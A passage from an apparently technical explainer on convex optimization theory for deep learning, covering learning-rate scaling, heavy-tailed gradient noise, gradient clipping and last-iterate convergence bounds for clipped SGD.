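*Universal scaling law* (2026) builds on later work of this kind, which it calls "convex dominance", and scales the peak learning rate as 1/√T. Quadrupling the number of steps T therefore halves the rate, as in the formula η = R/(G√T). The paper concludes that deep learning is convex-like despite its non-convex objective.

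These predictions can succeed for language models even though the ratio for GPT-2 was negative, partly because they are a weaker test than the ratio. Schaipp and colleagues set the distance and the gradient lengths to 1, so they compare only the shapes of the curves, not their heights. For the basic bound, a constant positive ratio c would multiply both terms, R²/(2ηT) and ηG²/2, by 1/c and leave the best step size unchanged. A learning-rate rule from convex theory can therefore be right for a run whose ratio is only 0.1. This argument does not apply to a negative ratio. The last-iterate bound also compares the iterates with one another, so it requires assumptions that the ratio does not measure. Schaipp and colleagues write that they have no explanation for the match, and they note that the theorem covers SGD, while the language models were trained with AdamW.

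They found that the sudden drop appears in the bound only if the gradient lengths do not shrink towards zero, and Tran and colleagues observed that GPT-2's gradient lengths did not. The drop also appears in the actual loss of a two-dimensional convex problem with kinks, so it requires neither a neural network nor non-convexity.

### Gradient norms and heavy tails

Logging the length of every gradient before clipping gives a check on the Lipschitz assumption. The proof for SGD uses the average squared length, so the running average of the squared lengths is the main number to track, along with the largest length so far. Averaging over a batch hides extreme gradients, since a batch of 128 examples reduces the standard deviation of independent noise by a factor of about 11. Single-example gradients show more, when there is enough memory to compute them.

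A rising average may come from the weights changing during the run rather than from rare, large gradients. Computing gradients on many batches with the weights frozen at a checkpoint separates the two effects.

The largest gradient length logged during training is only a lower bound on G, because the run may miss the examples with the largest gradients. If one in every T examples is extreme, a run of T steps, each on one randomly drawn example, misses all the extreme ones with a probability of about 37%. *Clipping the Price of Adaptivity at the Tail* attributes the weaker guarantees that come from not knowing R and G to such unseen examples.

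The gradient noise is the difference between the batch gradient and the full gradient. It is heavy-tailed if very large values are so common that its average squared length is infinite, but the average of its length to some lower power p, called the p-th moment, is finite. For example, if the noise length exceeds x with probability x^(−1.75) for every x ≥ 1, its 1.5-th moment is 7 but its average squared length is infinite. The largest of 20,000 draws is then typically about 290, and the largest of two million about 4,000, compared with about 3.9 and 4.9 for a standard normal variable.

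On a finite training set with the weights fixed, the noise is bounded, so its average square is finite. Heavy tails here mean that this average may be so large, and may depend so much on a few examples, that a bound containing it is useless for any realistic T. Last-layer training with cross-entropy avoids this problem because its gradients are never longer than √2·b.

### Clipping the gradient

Gradient clipping shortens long gradients to a threshold τ and leaves the others alone:

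clip(g) = min(τ, ‖g‖) · g/‖g‖.

Clipping at τ = 1 scales the gradient (30, −40) to (0.6, −0.8), and no clipped SGD step can be longer than ητ. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.05 diverged on F(w) = 25w². With clipping at τ = 1, the same step size moves the weight by 0.05 per step, from w = 1 to 0 in 20 steps.

But the objective is as steep as before. At w = 100 its slope is 5,000, and a clipped step of length 0.05 still changes the loss by 250. Clipping limits how far the weights move, but not how much the loss changes. It therefore does not make the objective Lipschitz, and choosing a finite τ is not enough for a theorem that assumes a Lipschitz constant G to apply.

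Clipping can also change the direction of the average gradient. Suppose the gradient of a single weight is +1 on 99% of the examples and −199 on the rest. The average is −1, so the weight should increase. If each example's gradient is clipped to a magnitude of at most 1, the average becomes +0.98, and training decreases the weight instead. A proof must therefore use a threshold high enough to make this bias negligible but low enough to prevent rare, very large gradients from causing harmful updates.

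Liu (2026), in *On the Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped Gradient Methods*, found thresholds that achieve both. The objective must be convex and G-Lipschitz on average over the examples, and the noise must have a bounded p-th moment for some p between 1 and 2 (2 included), with σ measuring its size. The threshold is constant during the run but grows with its planned length as T^(1/p), and the step size falls linearly towards zero. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the last iterate is then at most of order

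σR · (log(1/δ))^(1−1/p) / T^(1−1/p),

plus terms of order GR/√T and GR·log(1/δ)/T.

For p = 2, the noise has a finite average square and the main term falls as T^(−1/2), the usual rate. For p = 1.5, it falls as T^(−1/3). Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes 100 times as many steps for p = 2 and 1,000 times as many for p = 1.5. With σ = 1 and R = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an error of 0.1 takes 10,000 steps for p = 2 and a million for p = 1.5. For T = 20,000, the factor T^(1/p) in the threshold is about 141 for p = 2 and 737 for p = 1.5. Many runs instead clip at a small fixed value, which the theorem doesn't cover.

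No method can improve on the exponent 1 − 1/p for Lipschitz convex objectives. Liu proves the same rate when the objective is smooth instead of Lipschitz. The best earlier high-probability bound on the last iterate in that setting gave only T^(−1/3), even for p = 2. Under heavy-tailed noise, plain SGD may fail to converge on average, and its error can grow as a power of 1/δ instead of a power of log(1/δ).

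Both of Liu's theorems for this case still use the subgradient inequality towards the minimiser. They therefore give no guarantee for a run with a negative convexity ratio, such as the GPT-2 run, however well clipping controls the noise.
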